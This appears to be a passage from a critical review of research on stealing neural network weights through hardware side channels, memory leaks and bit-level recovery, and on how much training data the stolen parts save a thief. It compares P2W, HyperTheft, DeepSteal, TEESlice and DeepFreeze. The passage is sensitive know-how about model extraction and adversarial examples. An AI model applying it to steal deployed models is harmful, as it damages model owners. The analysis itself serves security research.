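The mismatch in input sizes is also hard to reconcile with P2W's requirement that the surrogate, the target and the copy have the same architecture. P2W used one decoder for both EEG and diabetes. Excluding biases, the first layer has 2,432 weights with the 19 EEG inputs and 1,152 with the 9 diabetes inputs. The chip would perform 1,280 more multiplications for EEG before reaching the second layer, so that layer would start later in the trace. A decoder trained on traces of one length would read the second layer's weights from the wrong part of a trace of the other length. Padding every input to a common length would solve this, and P2W may do so, but neither version of the paper describes it.

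Siyadatzadeh and colleagues left out the most informative control, which would have needed no new measurements. Since EEG and diabetes share a decoder, the researchers could have started the EEG copy from the decoder's estimates for the diabetes target, and the diabetes copy from its estimates for the EEG target. If the swapped copies had done just as well, the gain would have had nothing to do with what the target had learned.

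The copies may also have gained something just from starting with smaller weights, whatever the trace contained. Because squared error pulls uncertain estimates towards the mean, a decoder trained on random surrogates will tend to produce weights that are smaller than real ones. Training on a few records leaves much of the starting point unchanged, so small random starting weights add less noise to the finished network than large ones. Shuffling the estimates within each layer would test this explanation.

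### How much one trace can hold

If the surrogates contributed nothing useful, the information about the target's weights has to come from the trace. The diabetes network has 17,921 weights, but the decoder receives only 1,024 numbers. If the weights vary independently and by the same amount, and each number is a weighted sum of them, no linear method can recover more than 1,024/17,921 (5.7%) of their variance, even without noise. At that limit, the estimates would have a correlation of about 0.24 with the true weights. The 5.7% figure is a rough guide rather than a strict limit, because real power readings depend on the number of ones in each product, which is not a weighted sum of the weights.

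Training gives weights patterns that random weights lack, and a decoder that had learned those patterns could infer much about the weights from little information. The 2026 decoder could not have learned them because it was trained only on random weights. The 2025 decoder was trained on weights from trained networks, but those networks had learned other tasks.

A trace from a single input can also miss many weights. Because of ReLU, many of a layer's neurons, perhaps half, output zero for any given input. The next layer multiplies these zeros by its weights, and the products are zero whatever the weights are. Under the power model that Siyadatzadeh and colleagues use, those weights don't affect the trace. If half of the 128 neurons in the smaller network's first hidden layer output zero, this hides 4,096 of the next layer's 8,192 weights. The chip still has to fetch these weights from memory,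 which may affect the trace. Traces for several different inputs would reveal many of the hidden weights.

Other learned mappings from power to weights have needed far more measurements to recover far less. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used the same type of processor as P2W, an Arm Cortex-M4, and a tiny network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. They collected 50,000 practice traces from 500 sets of random weights and built a statistical profile of how the power readings vary with the result of one multiplication. Recovering one of the target's weights exactly then took 171 traces with varying known inputs for a 99% success rate, and 263 for 100%. The weight has 32 binary digits, so each of the 171 traces contributed about a fifth of a digit on average.

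Fillo and colleagues tried to recover every digit, which is more precision than a copy needs if it will be trained further. But their problem was also easier than P2W's, because they chose the first weight of the first layer, where they knew the number it would be multiplied by. A weight in a later layer is multiplied by a result that depends on all the layers before it. P2W's decoder would have to work out these intermediate results, at least implicitly, from the same trace.

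*TraceFormer* (Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz et al., 2025), from the same group as P2W, studies a narrower problem on chips that use electrical currents to multiply inside the memory and then convert each result into a digital number. Suitable inputs make the converter handle one weight at a time. On an emulated converter with 256 possible outputs, a decoder trained on a dataset of 25,600 traces identified the output with 93% accuracy. If that figure counts single binary digits and errors are independent, all eight digits would be right only 56% of the time. The decoder used 512 numbers from each trace to identify one value, while P2W uses 1,024 for a whole network. The experiment tested only whether the converter's output could be identified and did not train a copy of a network.

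Siyadatzadeh and colleagues give one direct measure of how well P2W recovers weights, but it is hard to interpret. They trained the decoder until it reached 85% accuracy but did not define accuracy for a matrix of continuous values. For the diabetes network, the matrix has 321 rows of 129 entries, or 41,409 entries in total, and 57% of them are zeros that pad short rows. If those zeros count towards accuracy, a decoder could get most of the matrix right without estimating any weights.

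Some evidence supports the result. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy dropped noticeably with fewer practice pairs, which suggests that the decoder learned something from the traces. They also measured real hardware in a laboratory with ordinary electromagnetic noise. And a network can work well with many inexact weights, so a weak correlation might be enough for a starting point. Still, the result is surprising, and it needs a replication with the missing controls before anyone relies on it.

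It is unknown whether the method would work for larger networks. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues leave these to future work, along with processors such as GPUs, which perform many multiplications at once. Both would make the task harder, because a larger network has more weights for every number in the shortened trace, and parallel multiplications overlap in the trace. The thief also needs access to the chip's power supply or electromagnetic emissions, and a clone of exactly the same type as the chip.

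### Generating weights that work

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn a leaked signal into weights that do the target's job, whether or not they resemble the target's own. Their targets run in encrypted memory, which some processors provide to hide a program from the machine's operator. Many of these processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an operator watching the encrypted memory can tell when a program writes the same value there twice in a row, but not what the value is. Neural networks do this often, partly because ReLU produces so many zeros. The leaked signal is a trace of these writes, a long list of yes-or-no observations of whether a value was repeated.

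Since such a list reveals most weights only indirectly, a decoder that tried to match them one by one would have little to go on. Yuan and colleagues changed what the decoder has to get right. An encoder E reduces a trace s to 64 numbers, and a decoder D expands them into a full set of weights for the copy. Training adjusts both to minimise

L(copy with weights D(E(s)), task)

where L is the copy's error on the task that the practice network was solving. P2W's decoder pays for every wrong weight equally, even if the weight makes no difference to the output. HyperTheft's decoder pays only for wrong answers. It can settle on any of the many sets of weights that work, so it also has no reason to average over different orderings of the neurons.

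The practice tasks never include the target's task. For CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues set aside two of the ten classes for the target and formed all 28 possible pairs from the other eight. For each pair, they trained a network to tell the two classes apart, recorded its power trace as it processed a picture, and had the decoder generate weights that separate the same pair. After this practice, a two-class target requires a single trace. For ten classes, they use at least one trace per class and generate a separate yes-or-no network for each class. Adding random noise to the 64 numbers yields different versions of the weights from the same trace, and the predictions from these versions can be combined by voting.

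The table shows results only for ResNet targets, without any training of the copy on the target's task. The ranges cover different targets and traces.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 90–95% | 86–89% | 88–90% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | 94–98% | 84–91% | 86–92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 90–95% | 78–82% | 78–86% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 90–95% | 68–73% | 70–75% |
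| ImageNet, 10 classes, 21 versions voting | 90–95% | 91–94% | 93–95% |

These copies separate classes that the decoder never saw. The average of its practice networks could hardly do that, so the traces must have contributed something. Yuan and colleagues simulated the observations for these targets in software and describe this kind of leak as noise-free, so the conditions were much better than P2W's.

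The fidelity on CIFAR-10 is also a little higher than the accuracies alone would produce. If a target with 92.5% accuracy and a copy with 80% accuracy made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 75% of pictures, but the observed range is 78 to 86%. Some pictures are hard for every network, which alone could explain the difference.

The trace's contribution is less certain. The trace depends on both the target's weights and the picture the target was processing. During training, the decoder always had to generate a network that outputs "yes" for the class of that picture. It could have learned to infer roughly what the picture looked like and build a detector for similar pictures. Part of the copy's accuracy would then come from a leaked example rather than from what the target had learned. Traces from an untrained network processing the same pictures would distinguish the two explanations.

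Unlike the P2W experiments, the HyperTheft experiments measured how much data a thief saves by starting from the generated weights. Yuan and colleagues let the thief send pictures of the right classes to the target and train the copy on its answers. They counted these queries as a percentage of the target's own training set. Starting from random weights, the copy needed at least 70% to match what the generated weights achieved with no queries, and at least 80% to reach the target's accuracy of 90 to 95%. Starting from the generated weights, it reached the target's accuracy with about 15%, at least a fivefold saving. If the target had trained on the standard 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of its two classes, the thief would need about 1,500 pictures, compared with at least 8,000 when starting from random weights.

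The figures for training from scratch look odd, however. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from about 80% to more than 90% when the share of the data used goes from 70% to 80%, which adds only one seventh more pictures. Accuracy rarely climbs that fast when a network already has thousands of examples. The three percentages are also identical for both kinds of CIFAR-10 target and for the ten-class ImageNet task, so they are probably coarse estimates. With better training, a network trained from scratch might reach 90% with much less data, which would reduce the saving.

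The thief also has a better alternative to a random start. Training the decoder already requires labelled pictures from eight other classes, so the thief could train an ordinary network on those classes and then continue with the target's two. Yuan and colleagues did not include this comparison, so their fivefold saving combines what the thief learned about the target from the trace with what any network could have learned from the thief's own pictures.

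## Some layers recovered and the rest retrained

P2W produces a rough estimate of every weight, whereas conventional power analysis works out one weight at a time, in the order the chip uses them. A thief who runs out of measurements therefore has the early layers almost exactly and little of use from the later ones. Qaiss and colleagues tested how much of three image networks this approach could recover, and how much less training data a thief needs after keeping the recovered layers. The more layers were recovered, the fewer labelled pictures the copy needed. But the recovered layers all came from simulated measurements without noise, and at a realistic noise level the recovery failed in the first layer.

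### How far the recovery gets

A chip computes a neuron's output by multiplying inputs by weights one at a time and adding each product to a running total. In the main simulations, a trace records how many bits of the running total change at each step. The thief predicts this number for each possible value of a weight, over thousands of known inputs, and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. Each prediction depends on the weights recovered earlier, so the thief has to start at the first layer.

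The first layer is the easiest to recover because the thief knows its inputs exactly and they vary widely. Inputs to later layers vary less because a classifier reduces many different pictures to a few classes, so its internal values become more alike toward the output. As with P2W, a weight whose input is nearly always zero barely affects the traces. Feeding the network random pixels led to more errors than real photographs did in nearly every layer.

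Networks with random weights were much harder to recover than trained ones. With 10,000 traces, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, because the signals either shrank towards zero or exceeded the largest number the chip's format can hold. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that untrained networks are poor test targets, although earlier studies often used them. The 2026 version of P2W trains its decoder only on untrained networks, but these are shallower.

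Rounding also makes different weights indistinguishable. The networks use 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2 but about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Suppose two candidate weights give products of 0.0100 and 0.0110. Adding these products to a running total of 1 gives different results, but adding either to a running total of 8 gives 8.0078, so the trace doesn't show which weight was used. Running totals tend to grow as products are added. For the second weight in a sum, the true value and its nearest neighbour gave the same total for about half of the inputs. For late weights, they almost always gave the same total.

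The table shows how many noise-free traces the thief needed for a network about as accurate as the target.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Target's accuracy | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | about 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | about 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Within VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. Three networks are limited evidence for a trend, but if the fourfold increase between 8 and 11 layers continued at the same rate, ResNet-18 would need about two million traces.

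The attempt with 200,000 traces failed at ResNet-18's penultimate layer, after about 2,400 hours of GPU time that would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Someone with the 50,000 labelled pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set could probably train a ResNet-18 from scratch for a few dollars, so theft at this cost makes sense only for a thief who can't get the data.

### Why slightly wrong weights still work

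With 5,000 traces, some of the weights recovered for the small classifier are still wrong. To find out why these errors don't reduce accuracy, Qaiss and colleagues ran the recovered networks alongside the target and counted how many intermediate values differed after each operation. ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, reduced the share of wrong values. Convolution, which applies a small grid of weights across the image, increased it, as did max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block.

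The difference comes from how many inputs each output depends on. ReLU takes one number at a time, so it can remove an error completely. A convolution adds hundreds of products, and one wrong input can make the sum wrong. However, this count treats a difference in the last digit the same as a large one, so it shows how errors spread but not how much harm they do.

Another test changed one weight in a group of 576 by the smallest possible amount and followed the running total. Within a few additions, rounding made the total identical to the correct one more than 80% of the time. This rounding prevents the thief from finding the exact weight, but it also makes a small error in the weight matter less.

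Some weights can be badly wrong without affecting accuracy. Many in VGG-11's penultimate layer were impossible to recover because their input was zero for every picture, which also meant they never influenced the output. They could matter to a thief who wants to use the network for a different task, if the new pictures produce nonzero inputs.

Large errors don't fade in this way. *A Practical Introduction to SCA Extraction of DNN Parameters* (2022) describes a "snowball effect", in which an error in one extracted weight leads to errors in others. Qaiss and colleagues found something similar in VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Reversing the signs of all the weights that produce one channel corrupts an input to the next layer and noticeably weakens the correlations there. They used this drop to detect and correct the wrong signs. The two accounts are compatible if tiny errors usually disappear and large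 ones spread.

### Retraining the missing layers

The thief can tell where recovery starts to fail, because the best candidate for each weight no longer stands out from the rest. In the partial-recovery experiment, Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point, gave the remaining layers new starting weights, and trained the network on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, with equal numbers from each class. They repeated this with different numbers of recovered layers and different amounts of data. They report the number of pictures needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy, up to a maximum of 50,000.

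In all three networks, having more recovered layers substantially reduced the number of pictures needed to reach the accuracy threshold. Few studies of stolen weights test data savings this directly. But the thresholds were high, at 83.35% for the small classifier, 91.68% for VGG-11 and 91.49% for ResNet-18. Suppose the recovered layers raised accuracy with 200 pictures from 40% to 75%, but reaching the threshold still took 40,000 pictures. This measure would show almost no benefit, even though a thief with only 200 pictures would have gained a lot.

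The saving probably comes from the features in the recovered layers rather than from having fewer weights left to train. In the small classifier, the first four layers contain 12% of the weights, and the seventh contains 48%. A thief who recovers the first four layers, which are half of the total, still has to train 88% of the weights.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), which recovers weights by observing a program's memory accesses, proposes a similar procedure as future work. The thief would copy the recovered weights into an untrained network, keep them fixed, and train the rest on the target's answers. The paper suggests this would suit image networks because they have a large proportion of their weights in the early layers. That can be true of fully connected networks that narrow towards the output, but Qaiss and colleagues' classifier has only a small proportion of its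 weights in its early layers.

They also used the retrained copies to make adversarial examples, pictures altered enough that a network misclassifies them but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The more recovered layers a copy had, the more often the target misclassified its adversarial examples. All of these copies were within 1.1 points of the target's accuracy, so accuracy can't explain much of the difference. The recovered layers apparently made the copies share the target's particular weaknesses.

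Several features of the experiment favour the thief. Qaiss and colleagues left the batch-normalisation settings out of the recovery problem, so the thief would have to obtain those as well. The thief's pictures come from the standard CIFAR-10 training set, on which the targets were presumably trained too, so the recovered layers may already have been fitted to those pictures. Qaiss and colleagues also compare the result with training from scratch, which doesn't show whether the early layers of a free public network would have saved as much data.

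### What early layers contain

A public network might well be enough for the first layer or two. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, note that networks trained on natural pictures almost always learn the same kinds of first-layer features, which detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers are more specific to the task.

To measure this, they randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, each with about 645,000 pictures, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them so that training could not change them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights on the other half. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy. Copying four or more reduced it further.

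Their control experiment is closer to the thief's situation. They copied the early layers of a network, froze them, and retrained the rest on the same half of ImageNet used to train the original. Freezing one or two layers again did no harm, and freezing six or seven did little. But freezing the first four or five made the new network less accurate than the original, even though the frozen weights were exact copies.

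Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers learn together and come to depend on each other in ways the upper layers can't relearn when trained alone. When they let the copied layers train too, the loss in performance disappeared. A thief who recovers layers only up to the middle of a network may therefore do better to keep training those layers than to freeze them. Qaiss and colleagues write that they "retained" the recovered layers but don't say whether they froze them.

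Fine-tuning copied layers can work better than freezing them, even with little data. The usual argument for freezing, which Yosinski and colleagues repeat as a rule of thumb, is that a large network could overfit a small dataset. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small network first learned one task from 600 pictures and then a new one from only 30. Averaged over eight runs, training from scratch gave 63.6% accuracy, freezing everything except a new final classifier gave 69.5%, and fine-tuning the whole network gave 76.7%. The fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate for the copied layers, because large updates from 30 pictures would have destroyed what those layers had learned.

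The frozen layers in that example came from a different task. Layers stolen from a network that already does what the thief wants need less adjustment, so freezing them should hurt performance less. The amount of data also matters. Matsoukas and colleagues found that networks trained on more medical images adapted more of their early layers instead of reusing them. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) similarly finds, from theory and small experiments, that features from an earlier task are crucial when the new task has few examples and add little when it has many.

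### Early layers or late layers

Research on protected hardware allows a more direct comparison. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the device's owner can't read. It is slow, so some developers put only a few layers inside it and run the others on an ordinary graphics chip, where a thief can read their weights exactly. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested what a thief could do with the exposed layers.

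They filled the gaps with weights from a public network of the same architecture, then trained the copy on the target's answers to a set of pictures less than 1% the size of the target's training data. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, that is fewer than 500 pictures. The table shows the accuracy of the copies for three of the five networks tested.

| Network and task | Whole target | Last layer missing | First four layers missing | No stolen weights |
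|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 10 classes | 83.7% | 77.2% | 63.6% | 24.4% |
| AlexNet, 100 classes | 56.6% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 95.9% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | 81.6% | 70.1% | 78.0% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-34, 10 classes | 91.1% | 86.3% | 30.9% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-34, 100 classes | 80.9% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 17.2% |

Neither end of the network was consistently more valuable. The copy without the last layer did better than the copy without the first four layers in 11 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset, and worse in the other 9. With 100 classes, losing the last layer was worse for all five networks. This makes sense, since the thief had to learn a new last layer from fewer than five pictures per class. ResNet-34's drop to 30.9% is harder to explain, because the smaller ResNet-18 lost only two points with the same number of layers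 missing.

The scores in the last column look too low. Those copies also started from public weights and learned from the target's answers, yet on ten classes they barely beat the 10% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues' copy did far better from public weights, although it learned from 10,000 answers. Li and colleagues report that the whole target was on average 4.57 times as accurate as a copy without stolen weights, but a stronger baseline would shrink that ratio. Comparing the incomplete copies with the whole target does not depend on that baseline.

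Missing early layers also did less harm here than they would in many thefts. The targets started from public weights, so the public versions of their early layers were probably close to the real ones. If a target had been trained from random weights, its neurons would be in a different order and the public layers wouldn't fit the recovered ones.

Li and colleagues also varied how many layers the thief had. In 17 of the 20 combinations, every set of late layers they tested gave the thief an advantage over having none, but the same was true of early layers in only 12. Power analysis recovers the early layers first, which is a disadvantage for a thief who relies on it. If the target started from a public network, those are also the layers the thief could most easily have replaced with layers from that network.

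The number of stolen weights is a poor guide to their value. In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) hid four late layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which contained more than 85% of the weights, but the thief could still make good use of the rest. The researchers then chose which weights to hide by estimating how much each group contributed to the target's training, and how much the parts of a picture it responds to differed from those in the public network. They hid about 8% of the weights, spread over early and late layers. The thief had exact values for the other 92% or so, but the resulting copy was roughly as poor as one made without any stolen weights.

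## Weights with missing or wrong bits

A thief who reads weights out of a computer's memory may get only a few binary digits of nearly every weight, or all the digits with some of them wrong. In the experiments on missing layers, the thief instead had exact values for some weights and nothing for the others. Rakin and colleagues tested a thief who had 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and the first binary digit of about 90% of a ResNet-18's weights. The copy scored 88.65%, compared with 72.68% for the same network trained from scratch and 93.16% for the target, so the stolen digits closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and the target.

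The model trained from scratch scored low for that many pictures, though, and a thief with plenty of unlabelled pictures could have beaten the copy without any stolen weights. The gain also depends on having most of the first digits, and it nearly disappeared with 60% of them.

### What one bit reveals

Small devices usually store each weight as a whole number written in eight binary digits, or bits, and multiply it by a fixed step size to get the real value. In the usual format, two's complement, the first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 01001101 is therefore 64 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 77 steps. The table shows what a thief knows about this weight after recovering different bits, and how far off a guess in the middle of the possible range could be.

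| Known bits | Possible values | Middle | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −128 to 127 | −0.5 | 127.5 |
| 0 _ _ _ _ _ _ _ | 0 to 127 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| 0 1 _ _ _ _ _ _ | 64 to 127 | 95.5 | 31.5 |
| 0 1 0 _ _ _ _ _ | 64 to 95 | 79.5 | 15.5 |
| _ _ _ _ _ _ _ 1 | odd numbers from −127 to 127 | 0 | 127 |

Knowing any one bit of a weight halves the number of possible values. Knowing the first bit also halves their range, while knowing the last bit hardly changes it. The second bit is of little use without the first. If the thief knows only that the second bit is 1, the weight lies either between −64 and −1 or between 64 and 127.

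The top bit also gives the weight's sign. If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve centred on zero, their signs alone have a correlation of about 0.8 with the weights. By comparison, the estimated limit for P2W's decoder on the diabetes network was about 0.24.

The middle of the range is a cruder guess than the table suggests, because trained weights cluster near zero. If their standard deviation is 32 steps, the positive weights average about 26 steps, well below the middle of their range at 63.5. Setting every weight to the middle of its range would leave a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 43 steps, compared with 32 for setting them all to zero. Much of this error comes from the weights being too large on average, which batch normalisation can correct. A thief who knew roughly how trained weights are distributed could also start them at magnitudes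 nearer to 26.

### Training with partly known weights

Setting the weights to these guesses does not produce a good network, so the thief still has to train it. Rakin and colleagues divide the weights into three groups:

- **All eight bits known.** The thief loads the exact value and freezes it.
- **The top bit known, perhaps with some of the bits after it.** The weight starts in the middle of its possible range, and training penalises it for moving away from there.
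- **No bits known, or only lower bits.** The weight starts from a random value and trains normally.

Training minimises

L = CE(f(x; W), y) + λ Σₗ ‖Wˡ − Wˡ_mean‖

The first term, cross-entropy, is the standard loss for classifiers and measures how badly the network f with weights W predicts the label y of a picture x. In the second term, Wˡ holds the partly known weights of layer l, and Wˡ_mean holds the midpoints of their ranges. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rakin and colleagues use small values, such as 0.0001, so a weight can end up some distance from its midpoint if that lowers the cross-entropy on the pictures. Finally, they drop the penalty and train on cross-entropy alone.

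With the penalty, the stolen bits keep influencing the weights during training, rather than only providing a better starting point. The 2022 conference version of the paper tests the penalty's effect using about 80% of the top bits and whatever other bits came with them. For ResNet-18, accuracy was 73.18% from scratch, 78.81% with the stolen bits but no penalty, and 86.32% with the penalty, so more than half of the 13-point gain came from the penalty. For VGG-11, the three scores were 70.76%, 78.65% and 81.03%, so most of the gain came from using the stolen bits without the penalty.

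### Accuracy with 4,096 pictures

The thief in these experiments has about 8% of the target's training pictures, with their correct labels, and cannot query the target. Rakin and colleagues trained three networks for each result and reported the worst. The table gives the results from the 2021 version of their paper.

| Network and task | Scratch | Copy | Target | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
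| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, top bits only | 72.68% | 88.65% | 93.16% | 78% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, top bits only | 70.9% | 79.84% | 89.96% | 47% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, all recovered bits | 70.9% | 84.67% | 89.96% | 72% |
| ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | 32.81% | 59.8% | 69.7% | 73% |

The largest gain in points was on CIFAR-100, where 4,096 pictures are only about 41 per class. VGG-11 benefited least from the top bits, but improved by almost five points when the thief also used the other recovered bits. This version of VGG-11 has 132 million weights, about twelve times as many as ResNet-18, so the pictures leave far more weights undetermined and the additional bits can help more.

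On German traffic signs, the network trained from scratch scored 98.67% and the target scored 99.05%. The difference is roughly 23 pictures in a test set of about 6,000, so there was almost nothing to gain. The copy scored 99.57%, slightly better than the target.

The stolen bits still helped the traffic-sign thief make adversarial examples that fooled the target more often, a benefit that the copy's accuracy doesn't measure. When Rakin and colleagues made the examples with the scratch network, the target classified 68.3% of them correctly, compared with 43.5% when they used the copy. The difference was much larger for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy on adversarial examples was 61.3% with the scratch network and 1.6% with the copy. The ResNet-18 copy also had higher fidelity, at 91.6% compared with 74.3% for the scratch network.

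The conference version also varies the number of pictures, using all the bits recovered from ResNet-18. The copy scored 71.2% with 1% of the training set, or about 500 pictures, and 79.2% with 2%. The scratch network needed 8% to reach 73.2%, so the copy needed between an eighth and a quarter as many pictures for that accuracy. Rakin and colleagues did not train scratch networks on the smaller sets, so these results don't show whether the advantage grows as the training set shrinks.

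### Too few bits, or too many

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, applied the same training method to smaller networks of the kind that run on microcontrollers, the simple processors in household and industrial devices. They simulated the theft and gave the thief 8% of the training data. After each pass through the data, they also reset any weight that had left its possible range to a value within it. The table compares their results with the ResNet-18 results from the conference version of DeepSteal.

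| Top bits recovered | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small image network, CIFAR-10 | Fully connected network, handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.6% | 40.6% | 64.5% |
| 70% | not reported | 54.6% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Target | 93.2% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| Scratch | 73.2% | not reported | not reported |

With 90% of the top bits, both of Hector and colleagues' copies came within about four points of their targets. With 60%, the digit copy scored only 64.5%, although it had about 4,800 labelled digits to learn from and even simple classifiers usually get close to 90% right with that many. The stolen bits probably made this copy worse than a model trained from scratch, but the comparison is indirect because there was no from-scratch baseline.

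ResNet-18 stayed at or above its baseline, but it closed only 17% of the gap with 60% of the top bits. With 80%, it closed 69%. A thief who stops early may therefore gain very little, even with more than half of the top bits.

Using more bits per weight can also make the copy worse. When the thief had about 60% of ResNet-18's top bits, using only those gave 76.6% accuracy, while using every recovered bit gave 74.3%, barely more than training from scratch. ResNet-34 lost a similar amount, and VGG-11 lost less than half a point. Adversarial examples made with the VGG-11 copy were slightly less effective than those made with a VGG-11 trained from scratch, although the copy was more accurate.

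For both ResNets, using the top bits alone remained slightly better at every later stage. At the last stage, ResNet-34 scored 90.2% with the top bits alone and 88.2% with the extra bits included. Only VGG-11 gained from the extra bits, and only at the later stages.

The thief could always ignore extra information, so it can't make the best possible copy worse, and the fault must lie in how training uses it. Rakin and colleagues blame the strictness of the penalty when the thief has few bits. Freezing weights seems at least as likely a cause. A thief who uses only the top bits freezes nothing, but one who uses every recovered bit freezes all the fully recovered weights, which made up more than half of ResNet-18 by the last stage. The frozen values may not suit the copy's other weights, a problem Yosinski and colleagues found when freezing whole layers. Starting from the fully recovered weights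 but letting them train would test this explanation.

### Unlabelled pictures instead of stolen bits

MixMatch, a method that uses no stolen weights, did better than DeepSteal in a 2021 comparison by Rakin and colleagues. With WideResNet-28, a wider relative of ResNet-18, MixMatch reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and DeepSteal reached 90.35%.

The MixMatch experiment used more data than DeepSteal, which had about 4,000 labelled pictures and no others. Jagielski and colleagues gave the thief all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures without labels and let it query the target on 4,000 of them. MixMatch guesses labels for the remaining pictures and trains on those guesses together with the target's answers, using altered versions of the pictures and other measures to reduce overfitting.

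This advantage probably didn't depend on querying the target. MixMatch needs some labelled pictures, but the labels can come from anywhere, and DeepSteal's thief already has 4,096. The main difference is the other 46,000 or so unlabelled pictures. Unlabelled photographs of animals and vehicles are easy to find, though few thieves would find a set that matches the target's training data as well as this one did. Medical scans are much harder to get, with or without labels.

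The number of labels had surprisingly little effect on MixMatch's performance, as the table of Jagielski and colleagues' results shows. The labels in both columns are the target's answers. The target itself scored 95.75%.

| Labelled pictures | Labelled pictures only | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.4% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 73.5% | 90.6% |
| 4,000 | 86.5% | 93.3% |

The middle column suggests a more serious problem for DeepSteal, which is that its ResNet-18 baseline was poorly trained. With 4,000 pictures and neither stolen weights nor unlabelled data, Jagielski and colleagues' network reached 86.5%. Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained from scratch on slightly more pictures, reached only 72.7%. The networks differ, and the target's answers may have been better training material than the dataset's labels, but the gap is 14 points. Against a baseline of 86.5%, the ResNet-18 copy's gain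 would shrink from 16 points to about 2, unless better training also improved the copy.

The same correction leaves a clearer gain for WideResNet-28. DeepSteal's 90.35% is about 4 points above the 86.5% from training on labelled pictures alone, and the conference version's 91.93% is about 5 points above that baseline. The conference version keeps this baseline but omits MixMatch. Rakin and colleagues explain that methods using unlabelled data assume a different kind of thief, one with access to more pictures and to the target model's outputs.

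An attacker could also combine stolen bits, which reveal part of the target's weights, with unlabelled pictures, which provide information about the task. MixMatch doesn't require random starting weights, so it could start from weights built with the stolen bits. If MixMatch alone gets within three points of the target's accuracy, the bits can add little accuracy on CIFAR-10. They might still improve the copy's adversarial examples, but neither experiment measured how well a MixMatch copy's adversarial examples fool the target.

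### Weights with errors in them

A wrong bit can do more damage than a missing one, because the thief doesn't know it is wrong. If the top bit of 01001101 is read as 1, the weight changes from 77 to −51, and the penalty then pulls it towards the middle of the wrong range. An error in the last bit changes the weight only to 76.

Rakin and colleagues found that about 95.7% of the bits they recovered were correct. They tested the effect of errors by flipping some of the known top bits at random. ResNet-18's accuracy hardly changed with 5% of the bits wrong, which reverses the signs of roughly half a million weights, and remained stable at 10%. The adversarial examples became gradually less effective beyond 5%. These errors were random, not chosen to do the most harm, and the copy was trained afterwards.

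Many networks store each weight in 32 bits instead of eight: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the size, and 23 for the remaining digits. DeepSteal's method worked about as well on a ResNet-18 in this format, with 89.8% accuracy using stolen bits and 72.2% from scratch. But a single wrong bit can cause an enormous error. Flipping the first exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last of the 32 bits changes it by less than a ten-millionth.

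*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) studied a thief who gets a complete set of 32-bit weights from a device's memory, with errors scattered through it. Errors were rare in the weights the researchers recovered. After they corrected implausibly large or small values, the copies reached at least 99.5% of the targets' accuracy without any training.

They then simulated a much worse recovery, in which 1% of the ones came out as zeros and 0.1% of the zeros as ones. If half of a weight's bits are ones, about one weight in six contains at least one error. Some copies lost 70% of the target's accuracy.

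To repair them, Won and colleagues first set implausible weights to zero, meaning those with a magnitude above 5 or below 0.00001. They then trained the copy by distillation, matching its output probabilities to the target's on a set of pictures. This thief can therefore query the target, unlike the one in DeepSteal. To limit overfitting, they skipped a random half of the weight updates at each training step.

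The table compares the repaired copies with networks trained from scratch on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, for three variants of a small image network. Won and colleagues report each network's shortfall, which is how far its accuracy falls below the target's, as a percentage of the target's accuracy. The share of the gap closed is calculated from these shortfalls as (scratch shortfall − copy shortfall) / scratch shortfall.

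| Network | Pictures | Scratch shortfall | Copy shortfall | Share of the gap closed |
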